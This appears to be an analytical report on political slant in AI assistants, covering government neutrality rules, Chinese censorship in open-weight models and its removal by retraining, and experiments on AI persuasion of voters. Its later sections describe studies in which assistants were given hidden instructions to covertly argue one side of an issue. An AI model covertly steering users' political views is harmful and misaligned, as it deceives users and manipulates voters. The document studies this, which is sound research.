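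The terms have since become stricter in places. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, strengthened the neutrality requirements in a draft clause in June 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of the draft, including those requirements. The version that took effect on 19 October included some changes the industry had asked for, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. The Pentagon issued its own guidance the same month.

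So far the order has had little visible effect on answers. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that when The Washington Post tested several leading models in June 2026, eleven months after the order, all of them leaned left, even Grok. ChatGPT mostly gave left-leaning arguments while Gemini usually presented both sides, according to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). The GSA clause came later, so its effects may not have appeared yet.

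Two companies had already moved towards the administration's politics without any such order. Faddoul notes in the Taipei Times that after Trump's inauguration, Apple told the people training its AI to avoid labelling his MAGA supporters "radical" or "extreme". Meta announced that its new open model would accommodate conservative views more than earlier ones. *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power* (Peter, 2025) mentions the view that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, was trying to please the administration. He may also have wanted conservative customers, or simply a less slanted model.

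The order's supporters can fairly argue that it addresses a problem competition has not solved. Most large models lean left, and disclosing system prompts and bias tests would make this lean easier to find. However, the only example of an ideological dogma that the order names is one the president's opponents tend to favour, and a later president could name a different one. Vendors also have to give their documents to the agencies, not to the voters who use the assistants.

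### Missouri's letters to four companies

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had allegedly put Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey called the answers misleading and demanded a huge range of internal documents, including everything about suppressing or down-ranking any input. He threatened the companies with a deceptive business practices claim under state consumer law, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*.

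The free-speech group FIRE notes in *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* that no lawsuit followed. There is no public evidence that any of the four companies changed its model in response to the threat. FIRE thinks the threat "no doubt" put considerable pressure on OpenAI, which is plausible but hard to check. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment to Platformer or didn't reply.

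Bailey did not write to xAI, although its chatbot, Grok, had just been calling itself "MechaHitler". Pressuring only some companies could distort competition, because a company that the government leaves alone can keep its slant while its rivals adjust theirs.

### Chinese content rules

China's government controls access to the whole domestic market, not just to its own contracts. Since August 2023, it has required generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and not to produce content that undermines state power. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

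Faddoul writes in the Taipei Times that Chinese chatbots' filters remove all references to the Tiananmen Square massacre. Chinese models also refuse political questions more often than foreign models do, and give shorter and less accurate answers. The gap is smaller on less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology isn't the whole explanation, but this comparison can't prove that the rules are the cause.

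China has several strong developers that compete hard with one another, but this has not given Chinese users a domestic assistant that will discuss Tiananmen freely. Users who can reach foreign models can still get a different answer. If every large government imposed rules like China's, developers in other countries would provide less of a check.

### Whether companies and courts can resist

American companies can refuse government demands more easily. Anthropic gained users after it rejected the Pentagon's terms, although that dispute was not about how AI models answer political questions. The objections to GSA's draft also show that companies will openly contest neutrality rules when they can do so together through a public consultation.

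The courts may also protect developers. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court sided unanimously with the National Rifle Association against a New York regulator who had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that Bailey likewise could not use the threat of a consumer-protection case to change how chatbots rank Trump. Evelyn Douek of Stanford agreed that his case was absurd, but warned that the law matters little if companies would rather appease officials than fight them. A company can quietly change a system prompt without giving a court anything to review.

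This protection is strongest if a chatbot's output counts as speech. FIRE argues that it does, because developers and users express themselves through AI much as writers and directors do through their media. Without that protection, it says, officials could dictate answers. Opponents argue that nobody at the company chose the words or even knew what they would be. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over a teenager's death, a judge rejected the claim that chatbots have free speech, according to a May 2025 Washington Post headline cited in *Ask ChatGPT* (2025). The ruling came from a trial judge, so it doesn't bind other courts.

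If strong speech protection shields a developer's answers from the government, it probably also shields an owner who deliberately favours one party, and makes it harder to pass laws against doing so.

Competition also does less to restrain the government as a customer. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all won defence contracts in 2025 worth up to $200 million each. A buyer can usually specify what it wants, and having several sellers makes that easier, as the Pentagon found when it turned from Anthropic to OpenAI. Several firms are harder to silence than one if the government has to win over all of them. If it needs only one and the rest fear losing the business, it can bargain with them more easily.

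How much this matters to voters depends on whether companies keep separate versions for the government. OMB lists customisable instructions, added on top of a model's own system prompt, among the controls that agencies may ask about. A vendor could use these to satisfy an agency without changing its public assistant. This takes little work if the agency only wants different instructions, but if it wants a model trained differently, the vendor may find it easier to sell everyone the same model.

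## Whether open-weight models offer a real alternative

A government can pressure OpenAI or Google, but neither it nor the developer can change a model that somebody has already downloaded. This is why open-weight models appeal to people who distrust the large providers. People can run such a model privately, and researchers can examine its parameters instead of relying on what the developer tells them. Anyone who dislikes the political leaning of its answers can train it further until they change. If all of this works in practice, no developer can prevent its users from leaving or secretly change a downloadable model's slant.

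The claim about unseen changes is the most solid. A downloaded file stays the same, so an audit of it remains valid for as long as people use that file, whereas a hosted assistant can change after it is audited. Access to the parameters also allows tests that outsiders can't run on ChatGPT. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 from before and after post-training. The researchers trained the earlier version to reproduce the later one's internal activity on harmless text. The two then matched closely, except on topics that are politically sensitive in China. The same procedure showed no such gap in Meta's Llama 2, so the difference evidently came from Qwen's post-training.

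Such tests can show that a model treats Taiwan unusually, but they provide little evidence of who decided that it should. Colville, Yang and colleagues point out in *Guided Intelligence* that developers of open-weight models usually keep their training data and code private.

An open-weight model gives a voter a real alternative only if it is good enough to use, she can get it outside its developer's control, and its slant is no worse than the slant she is trying to escape.

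### How far behind the best ones are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found when a publicly available closed model had first matched its score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had matched its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, although Amazon had released it only two days before.

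Other estimates of the gap are larger. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. US government evaluators found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind when they tested it in April, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Estimates also depend on the test used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4–6 months on those with public questions and 8–10 months on those with private ones. Models may have seen some of the public questions in training, so the smaller figures could understate the gap.

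Even an eight-month lag matters little to someone who wants to know what a tax proposal would do. The benchmarks mostly test skills such as coding, mathematics and science, and a model that trails on those may explain a ballot measure just as well. But people choose an assistant mainly for tasks other than political questions, where a small lead can be enough to keep them. The newsletter Interconnects notes that many people still pay for the most capable closed model even though open ones have improved.

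That lead can disappear for a while. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when Moonshot launched the model in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on a different index. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. So quality is no longer the main reason to doubt that open-weight models are a real alternative.

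### Three ways to use an open-weight model

Running the model oneself gives the most independence, but the best models are far too big for a home computer. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro is based, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Even heavily compressed to half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, which requires 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. A model with 7 billion parameters needs 3.5 gigabytes at the same compression and fits on an ordinary laptop, but it is far less capable.

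Judging by downloads, small models seem much more popular than large ones. Colville and colleagues report over 9.5 million downloads of one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in October and November 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking, a much larger model, had about 240,000 in its first month. According to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that was a tenth as many as DeepSeek R1 had after a month, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss had.

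Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. One company may download a model once and serve it to a million people, while an automated system may download the same file thousands of times. Nobody seems to publish a count of people who run models at home, or of how many of them ask the models about politics.

Many more people probably reach open-weight models through companies that host them. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, by August 2026 one host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. That was about twice what OpenAI had handled through its developer interface at the end of March. But a token count doesn't measure political use, and much of this traffic probably comes from software that writes code or processes documents. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) forecasts that open models will gain ground mainly in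 repetitive automation.

Hosting moves control of the system prompt from the developer to the host, and users may not know whose model they are using. Colville and colleagues note that the licences on Chinese models generally let a company build a product without naming the underlying model. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that the coding company Cursor drew criticism in March for basing its Composer 2 model on Kimi 2.5. A user who doesn't know that her assistant runs on Kimi can hardly choose or avoid it because of the model's politics.

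The easiest way to use an open-weight model is through its developer's own app, and DeepSeek's was one of three apps that accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps in early 2026. Someone who uses the app depends on its developer as much as a ChatGPT user depends on OpenAI, even though the model is free to download. New models may also be available through the developer's service before they can be downloaded. For example, Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and released the parameters on 4 November.

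### The politics of the leading open-weight models

At least seven Chinese developers now release capable open-weight models, according to *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI. All of them work under China's content rules.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and BaiChuan 60%, while no non-Chinese model refused more than 3%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

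A model might refuse such questions simply because it is cautious about politics. To test this, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese it refused and pointed to official channels. These are the refusal rates in English:

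| Models | Request about China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Two small open-weight (one Chinese, one American) | 37% | 22% | 22% |

The Chinese models also refused far more often when the request involved organising other people, even in support of the government. That fits what researchers know about Chinese censorship, which especially targets collective action. But the American models were also more likely to refuse requests about China, so not all of the difference comes from Chinese rules.

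Counting refusals understates the problem. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, found few outright refusals but many answers that omitted sensitive material or replaced it with official framing. When Liu and colleagues repeated their test in Chinese, the Chinese models avoided the request without openly refusing it in 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English.

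Official Chinese positions turn up even in Chinese models' answers about other countries, which may matter to American or German voters who don't care much what an assistant says about Tiananmen. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak institute CEIAS, tested four Chinese models on the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. One answer about how Australia views the international order soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On sensitive topics such as human rights and political opposition, Kimi K2.5 switched to party messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter, whichever country the question was about.

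Official framing varied widely by model and language. On the ten worst-affected topics, 24% of answers in English and 59% in Mandarin had substantial official framing. For Zhipu's GLM-5, the share was 8% in English and 62% in Mandarin, while for Qwen 3.5 it was about 14% in both. These figures are less certain than they look, because Claude did the scoring, each model answered each question only once, and the company that routed the questions may have used hosts with their own system prompts.

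CAISI found a similar difference between languages in Kimi K2 Thinking, whose answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Its parent agency, NIST, had earlier found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models did. The US government has an interest in such findings, but the academic studies found similar results.

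The Swedish test and *IssueBench* showed that Chinese models can be very close to American ones on issues that don't involve China. A conservative who leaves ChatGPT because it seems too liberal could therefore find a similar lean in an unaltered Chinese model, along with a bias about China.

### What retraining has achieved

The censorship in Chinese models comes partly from filters on the developer's own service, and downloaded copies don't have those filters. But *R1dacted* (2025) found that DeepSeek R1 also censors when people run it on their own machines. DeepSeek V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, censored only about 13% of the 10,030 prompts that R1 censored. This suggests that much of R1's censorship came from a late stage of training, which is the stage whose effects outsiders have the best chance of undoing.

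In 2025, the search company Perplexity tried to remove Chinese censorship from DeepSeek's R1. According to The Decoder, the company identified about 300 topics that China censors, used them to collect 40,000 prompts in several languages, and trained R1 on factual answers. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page for the resulting model, reports that the model discussed sensitive subjects freely in a test of over 1,000 examples and was as good at mathematics and reasoning as the original.

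Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, then tested a 70-billion-parameter version. It stayed uncensored at full precision, but when they stored each parameter in 8 bits to save memory, it again refused questions, in line with the party's position. *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing* suggests that the change made by retraining was so fragile that rounding errors could undo it. Compression lets people run large models on modest hardware, so this fault would have affected the users who wanted to avoid a hosted service.

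Microsoft used much more data for its version of R1, *MAI-DS-R1*, training it on about 350,000 examples covering topics with reported biases, plus 110,000 on safety. Microsoft said that it answered most of the questions R1 had blocked and did better than Perplexity's version. Few people seem to have wanted it for long. *MAI DS R1*, its page on the hosted-model marketplace OpenRouter, lists no provider since 12 December 2025. Perplexity's version was still getting about 57,000 downloads a month late that year. Both were altered copies of R1, a January 2025 model that newer models soon overtook. Anyone who wants an uncensored version of the current best model has to repeat the work with every release.

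Most companies that adapt Chinese models aren't trying to remove the censorship, and it often survives. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some that others had built on Chinese models, and found official Chinese guidance in all of them. The Japanese company Abeja had adapted Qwen2.5 for business use in Japanese, and when asked about human rights in Xinjiang, its model once replied that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. NurAI, a Malaysian assistant based on DeepSeek V3 and designed to follow Islamic law, gave a balanced answer in English about the history of Taiwan as "its own country". When the testers typed "it's" by mistake, NurAI insisted that Taiwan had always been part of China. These were small qualitative tests, with three attempts per question, but they show how a slant can survive where a developer wouldn't think to look.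 Colville and colleagues add that the cost of retraining discourages companies from doing it thoroughly.

A cheaper approach is distillation, which leaves the Chinese model unchanged and uses its answers to train another model. CTGT, an American AI company, used DeepSeek V4 Flash to train OpenAI's gpt-oss on finance, then tested both on 152 pairs of questions. Each pair matched a sensitive Chinese subject with a similar foreign one, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla, reported the results on the forum Hacker News in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. On the main political pairs, DeepSeek's answers about China scored 45 points worse out of 100 than its answers about other countries. The models trained on DeepSeek's answers were within one point of the original gpt-oss.

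This result is encouraging, but the finance lessons contained nothing sensitive about China. By contrast, Ko cites evidence that R1 passed its censorship on to models distilled from it. One of the censored models that Rager and colleagues tested was an American Llama model that DeepSeek had retrained, so starting with an American model is evidently not enough to prevent censorship. The subject of the teaching examples probably matters most, so a company that uses DeepSeek to teach a model accounting has less to worry about than one that uses it to teach current affairs.

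All these efforts had a fairly clear target, because few people outside China dispute that the Tiananmen massacre happened. There is no such agreement about abortion or immigration. Retraining can change a model's lean on those issues, as the experiments with left-coded and right-coded text showed, but whoever retrains the model has to choose the direction. Perplexity's users got Perplexity's idea of a factual answer in place of DeepSeek's. A party or lobby group could use the same methods to build a model with a stronger slant than the original.

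Retraining therefore seems more useful for diluting a developer's influence than for correcting it. It lets many more organisations decide how a model answers, including some whose aims differ from those of every large developer. That variety could matter, because Collina and colleagues found that competition can fail users when each provider has to offer everyone the same model.

### Whether the option to leave restrains closed providers

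Open-weight models might discipline closed providers even if hardly anyone uses them, because the threat of losing users can be enough. Suppose a closed assistant is worth $v_c$ a month to a user, the best open-weight alternative is worth $v_o$ (allowing for its own slant), and switching costs her $k$ in trouble. She will put up with a slant as long as the harm she sees in it, $h$, satisfies

$$h \le (v_c - v_o) + k.$$

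With invented values of $30, $27 and $2, the provider can impose a slant that bothers her by up to $5 a month. If the open-weight model catches up completely, the limit falls to $2. A slant she doesn't notice has an $h$ of zero, so no alternative can limit it, however good or cheap.

An open-weight model also adds nothing for a user who would be happier with another closed assistant. An angry ChatGPT user can already switch to Claude or Gemini. Open-weight models matter most when all the closed assistants share the same slant, for instance on AI liability, or when a government has pressured all of their developers. Even then, most users will not rent 18 data-centre chips to run a model themselves. A more plausible threat to closed developers is that a new company will retrain an open-weight model and offer it as an ordinary app, as Perplexity was in a position to do, without the enormous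 expense of training a model from scratch.

Evidence that this threat works would be a closed provider reducing a slant soon after a good open-weight model without that slant appeared, and only on the issues where the two differed. Internal documents in which managers worried about losing users over political answers would be even better evidence. Researchers could also compare countries that restrict Chinese models with similar ones that don't, provided that the closed assistants answer differently in each country. No published study appears to have done any of this.

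The evidence that does exist is about money. SemiAnalysis describes pressure from open models on closed developers' profit margins and on how much use they allow their subscribers, and *Red Lines* says Chinese developers set their prices to undercut American ones. (The best of them may no longer need to. Willison found that Kimi K3.1 Pro cost the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, though only half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.)

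Pressure on prices does not necessarily restrain political slant, because the customers who can most credibly threaten to leave mostly have no political reason to do so. A business that processes millions of invoices compares prices carefully and can change models easily, but it doesn't care how the model answers questions about immigration. Voters may care, but few have the skill or hardware to run their own model.

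American law could also make leaving harder. Albergotti reported in July that the Trump administration was debating how to handle Chinese open-weight models, and an article in Just Security in August called for direct action to weaken China's AI developers. If the United States banned the Chinese models, Americans would have to rely on domestic ones such as Ergo, which are further behind the best closed models and come from companies subject to the same government as OpenAI and Google. People could keep any copies they had already downloaded, but those copies would soon fall further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models when Moonshot released its parameters, and 93 days behind a month later.

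## How far one developer could move voters, and who would notice

If most users stay with a slanted assistant, its influence depends on how much its answers sway them. Experiments give very different estimates of this, mainly because some test overt persuasion and others test covert persuasion. Overt persuasion means a model spends a whole conversation trying to change someone's mind, while covert persuasion means a provider inserts its argument into conversations about other things.

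### Conversations meant to persuade

Overt persuasion works well. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) paid 76,977 British adults to take part in experiments covering 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement out of 100, talked to a model for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Those who talked to a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved almost 12 points more than a control group did. Roughly 40% of the initial effect remained a month after people talked to an earlier version.

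Post-training and instructions affected a model's persuasiveness more than its size did. Two versions of GPT-4o with different post-training but no other differences were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, while the researchers' fitted curve predicts a gain of 1.6 points from ten times as much computing power. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

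Smaller companies can use these methods too. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open-weight model generate several replies and send the one most likely to persuade. This raised the model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched an older version of GPT-4o.

Models can now persuade better than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several leading models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation. The models moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They also raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers. Much of the models' advantage came from writing more, with 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it tied with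 debaters who had since had extra coaching.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested models that argued for a candidate. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the think tank AEI, reports that about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, and the effects in Canada and Poland were larger. But someone whose preference for Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 will almost certainly still vote for Trump, so a 3.9-point shift would change far fewer than 3.9% of votes.

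All these experiments measure the effect of persuasive conversations that the researchers arranged. Lin's participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). A developer that wants to influence an election has to start such conversations with people who came for something else, such as help with a spreadsheet.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both kinds of persuasion in one experiment. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks to get to know it. In August 2026 the researchers assigned 3,160 of them at random to three groups:

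- 1,422 people got a covert persuader for eight weeks. A hidden instruction told the assistant to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everybody, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. It was to do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two.
- 1,106 people used the assistant without that instruction.
- 632 people also used the ordinary assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

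They chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs and money. AI developers also have a plausible interest in it, since a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's Sam Altman has studied it as a response to job losses from AI.

The table gives the effects in the direction the assistant argued, with 95% confidence intervals for the changes in opinion. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. For the ballot-style item, the researchers counted anyone who supported payments of $1,500 a month as voting in favour.

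| | Eight weeks covert | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Ballot-style item, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Perceived bias, in standard deviations | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Perceived attempt to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

One overt conversation moved opinion about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion. Both models had moved opinion strongly when Velez and colleagues tested them in overt conversations before the launch, so the weak covert effect was not due to an inability to persuade.

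### Why the covert effect was so small

After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised that share to 60% by the end. Even so, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. The assistant would have had fewer chances to bring up most other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, the war in Iran in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

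But rarity explains only part of the gap. The hidden instruction raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. If each of those people had moved as far as people did after an overt conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that, so the covert arguments must also have been much less persuasive. They were shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the overt conversation.

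Velez and colleagues also used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many chances the assistant would have to persuade them. The third with the most predicted chances had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. This is weak evidence that more exposure has no effect. If every persuasive conversation had the same small effect, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations more than the bottom third, and an experiment of this size could easily miss that difference.

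Timing may explain some of the difference. The researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, while many of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, almost three times the average. However, the researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, and people who discuss money the day before a survey may differ from the rest. If the effect fades quickly, a developer could sway voters more by concentrating its efforts in the last few days before a vote.

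An earlier test on the same platform suggests that secrecy is not the main obstacle. Velez and colleagues asked participants to discuss social media with an assistant, and gave some of the assistants a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health. People who talked to those assistants moved 0.17 standard deviations further in favour of social media than people whose assistant gave a balanced account. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and had almost disappeared by nine weeks. A hidden instruction can therefore work fairly well if the user is already discussing the subject at length.

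### How often people ask assistants about elections

A developer has its best opportunity to influence voters when they raise politics themselves, but they seldom do. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. Politics, public policy and social issues as a whole accounted for 5.75% of the conversations, elections or voting for 0.51%, and requests for a voting recommendation for 0.01%.

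Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used Anthropic's data from April and May and found that a similar share of conversations, about half a percent, were about politics. Only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. The share of political conversations rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May, so interest does increase as a vote approaches.

A small share of conversations can involve many people. People in Velez's covert group had about 65 conversations each over eight weeks. If 0.51% of conversations concerned elections and these were spread evenly across users, 28% of people who talked to an assistant that often would discuss an election at least once in that time. A smaller group probably has most of these conversations. Van Green found that 8% of American adults, or roughly one in six chatbot users, were using chatbots for information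 about the midterms.

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going over his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican but avoids candidates from Trump's MAGA movement. He described the chatbot as "kind of a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, warned that users like Johnson may become more confident without learning much.

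Assistants also give advice if people press them. Claude at first refused to advise the Los Angeles voter, but after she asked for strategic options and links to progressive groups, it told her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, over another candidate she was considering, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The day before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong. A developer that wanted to steer voters would already have opportunities in such conversations.

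### Turning the effects into votes

Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT. If covert steering moved each of them by the 1 point in the Velez experiment, and they were as likely to vote as anyone else, the preferred side's share would rise by 0.44 points. The margin would change by almost 0.9 points, because the other side would lose the same share. That would turn a defeat by 50.4% to 49.6% into a narrow win, but most races aren't that close.

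Rivals can reduce this shift or add to it. About a quarter of adults use Gemini. The table assumes that each assistant moves its users by 1 point, and that people who use both ChatGPT and Gemini are influenced by both.

| Who steers | Shift in vote share |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 0.44 points |
| ChatGPT one way, Gemini the other | 0.19 points |
| ChatGPT and Gemini the same way | 0.69 points |
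| Every assistant the same way | 0.5 to 1.2 points |

The last row is a range because only about half of adults use a chatbot, but many of them use several. The total is 0.5 points if nobody moves more than once, and about 1.2 if every additional assistant has its full effect. A smaller rival has to move each of its users further to cancel out a larger one's effect. Gemini would have to move each of its users by about 1.8 points to cancel out ChatGPT's.

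Models can shift people's opinions in the same direction even if nobody tells them to persuade. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans talked with models from six developers about policy proposals or, in a control group, about travel. The policy conversations changed people's views, and the models' effects did not differ significantly overall. However, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences. The influence was not necessarily bad, since opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had after organised public deliberations with balanced materials and competing experts.

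The 0.44-point estimate is very uncertain. The interval around the 1-point effect includes zero, and multiplying both ends by 44% gives a range from −0.7 to 1.6 points. The main opinion scale gives a more precise comparison. Covert persuasion was 9.5% as strong as the overt conversation on that scale, and 9.5% of 21 points is 2 points per user. That would raise the estimate to about 0.9 points, which is still small but would matter in more races.

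Each person in the experiment also heard the case against their own view of basic income, whereas a developer that favours one side would push everybody the same way. Users who already agree have no vote to change, although steering might keep a few from defecting. If half the users already agreed, the estimate would fall to around 0.2 points. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on polarised issues or in a prominent election, where opinions are firmer.

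On the other hand, they tested only a cautious instruction, and a determined developer could train its model to persuade. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues increased persuasiveness by as much as 51% through post-training. If covert persuasion improved by the same proportion, which nobody has tested, the effect would grow from 0.44 points to about 0.7. A provider could also steer which websites its assistant draws on. Velez's participants had used their assistant for only a month and were told at sign-up that they might see persuasive material, whereas real users may have trusted theirs for years.

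Overt persuasion reaches fewer people than covert steering but could move as many votes. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, a commercial analysis of user conversations, found that 70–85% of people who asked about the parties or the midterms did so on ChatGPT. If that holds for the 8% of adults in Van Green's survey, ChatGPT was advising about 6% of adults. If it moved all of them by 21 points, the vote share would shift by 1.2 to 1.4 points. But votes for well-known candidates are harder to change than opinions on basic income. If only 40% of the effect lasted until election day, the shift would be about half a point, roughly what covertly steering all ChatGPT users might achieve. Even a shift of 1.4 points is well below what complete deference to an assistant would produce.

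### What users notice, and whether they leave

In Velez's study, the covert group rated their assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than people with the ordinary assistant rated theirs. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations on each question. These differences are small, roughly 0.13 points on a five-point scale, but the averages include the 40% of the group who never encountered basic income in a conversation.

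That is some support for the idea that competition restrains developers. But neither trust in the assistant nor use of it fell measurably. The covert group sent four fewer messages per person than the others over the whole period, with an interval from 14.5 fewer to 6.5 more.

The researchers paid everyone $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, so the usage result is not a fair test of whether people would leave. The covert group averaged 65 conversations, below the 80 needed to earn every payment, so many people may have used the assistant mainly for the money. Without payment, some might have acted on their doubts. But people often say they will stop using a product and then carry on, and commercial assistants are harder to give up than one built for an experiment. The evidence shows a small loss of goodwill, but not whether a provider would lose customers as a result.

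Steering more openly would be riskier. Velez and colleagues took the first messages from 437 of the covert group's conversations and generated new replies under the overt instruction. A model trained to predict which answers people like scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the overt ones. A provider that steers more forcefully therefore makes its answers less appealing and its motive more obvious.

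People who suspect a bias may stay with an assistant but believe it less. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that its training data favoured sources from the party they opposed, and saw a photo of Altman with one of that party's politicians. This warning reduced persuasion by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). People who saw it argued back more, and 22% of them completely reversed their view, compared with 34% of those who weren't warned.

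Competition could therefore limit a developer's influence even over people who never switch assistants, because a rival or a journalist could weaken the effect of a slant by exposing it. But warnings also work against honest assistants. In this experiment, ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists and had been told to remain truthful, so the warning made sound information less persuasive. A developer could discredit a more accurate rival by calling it partisan.

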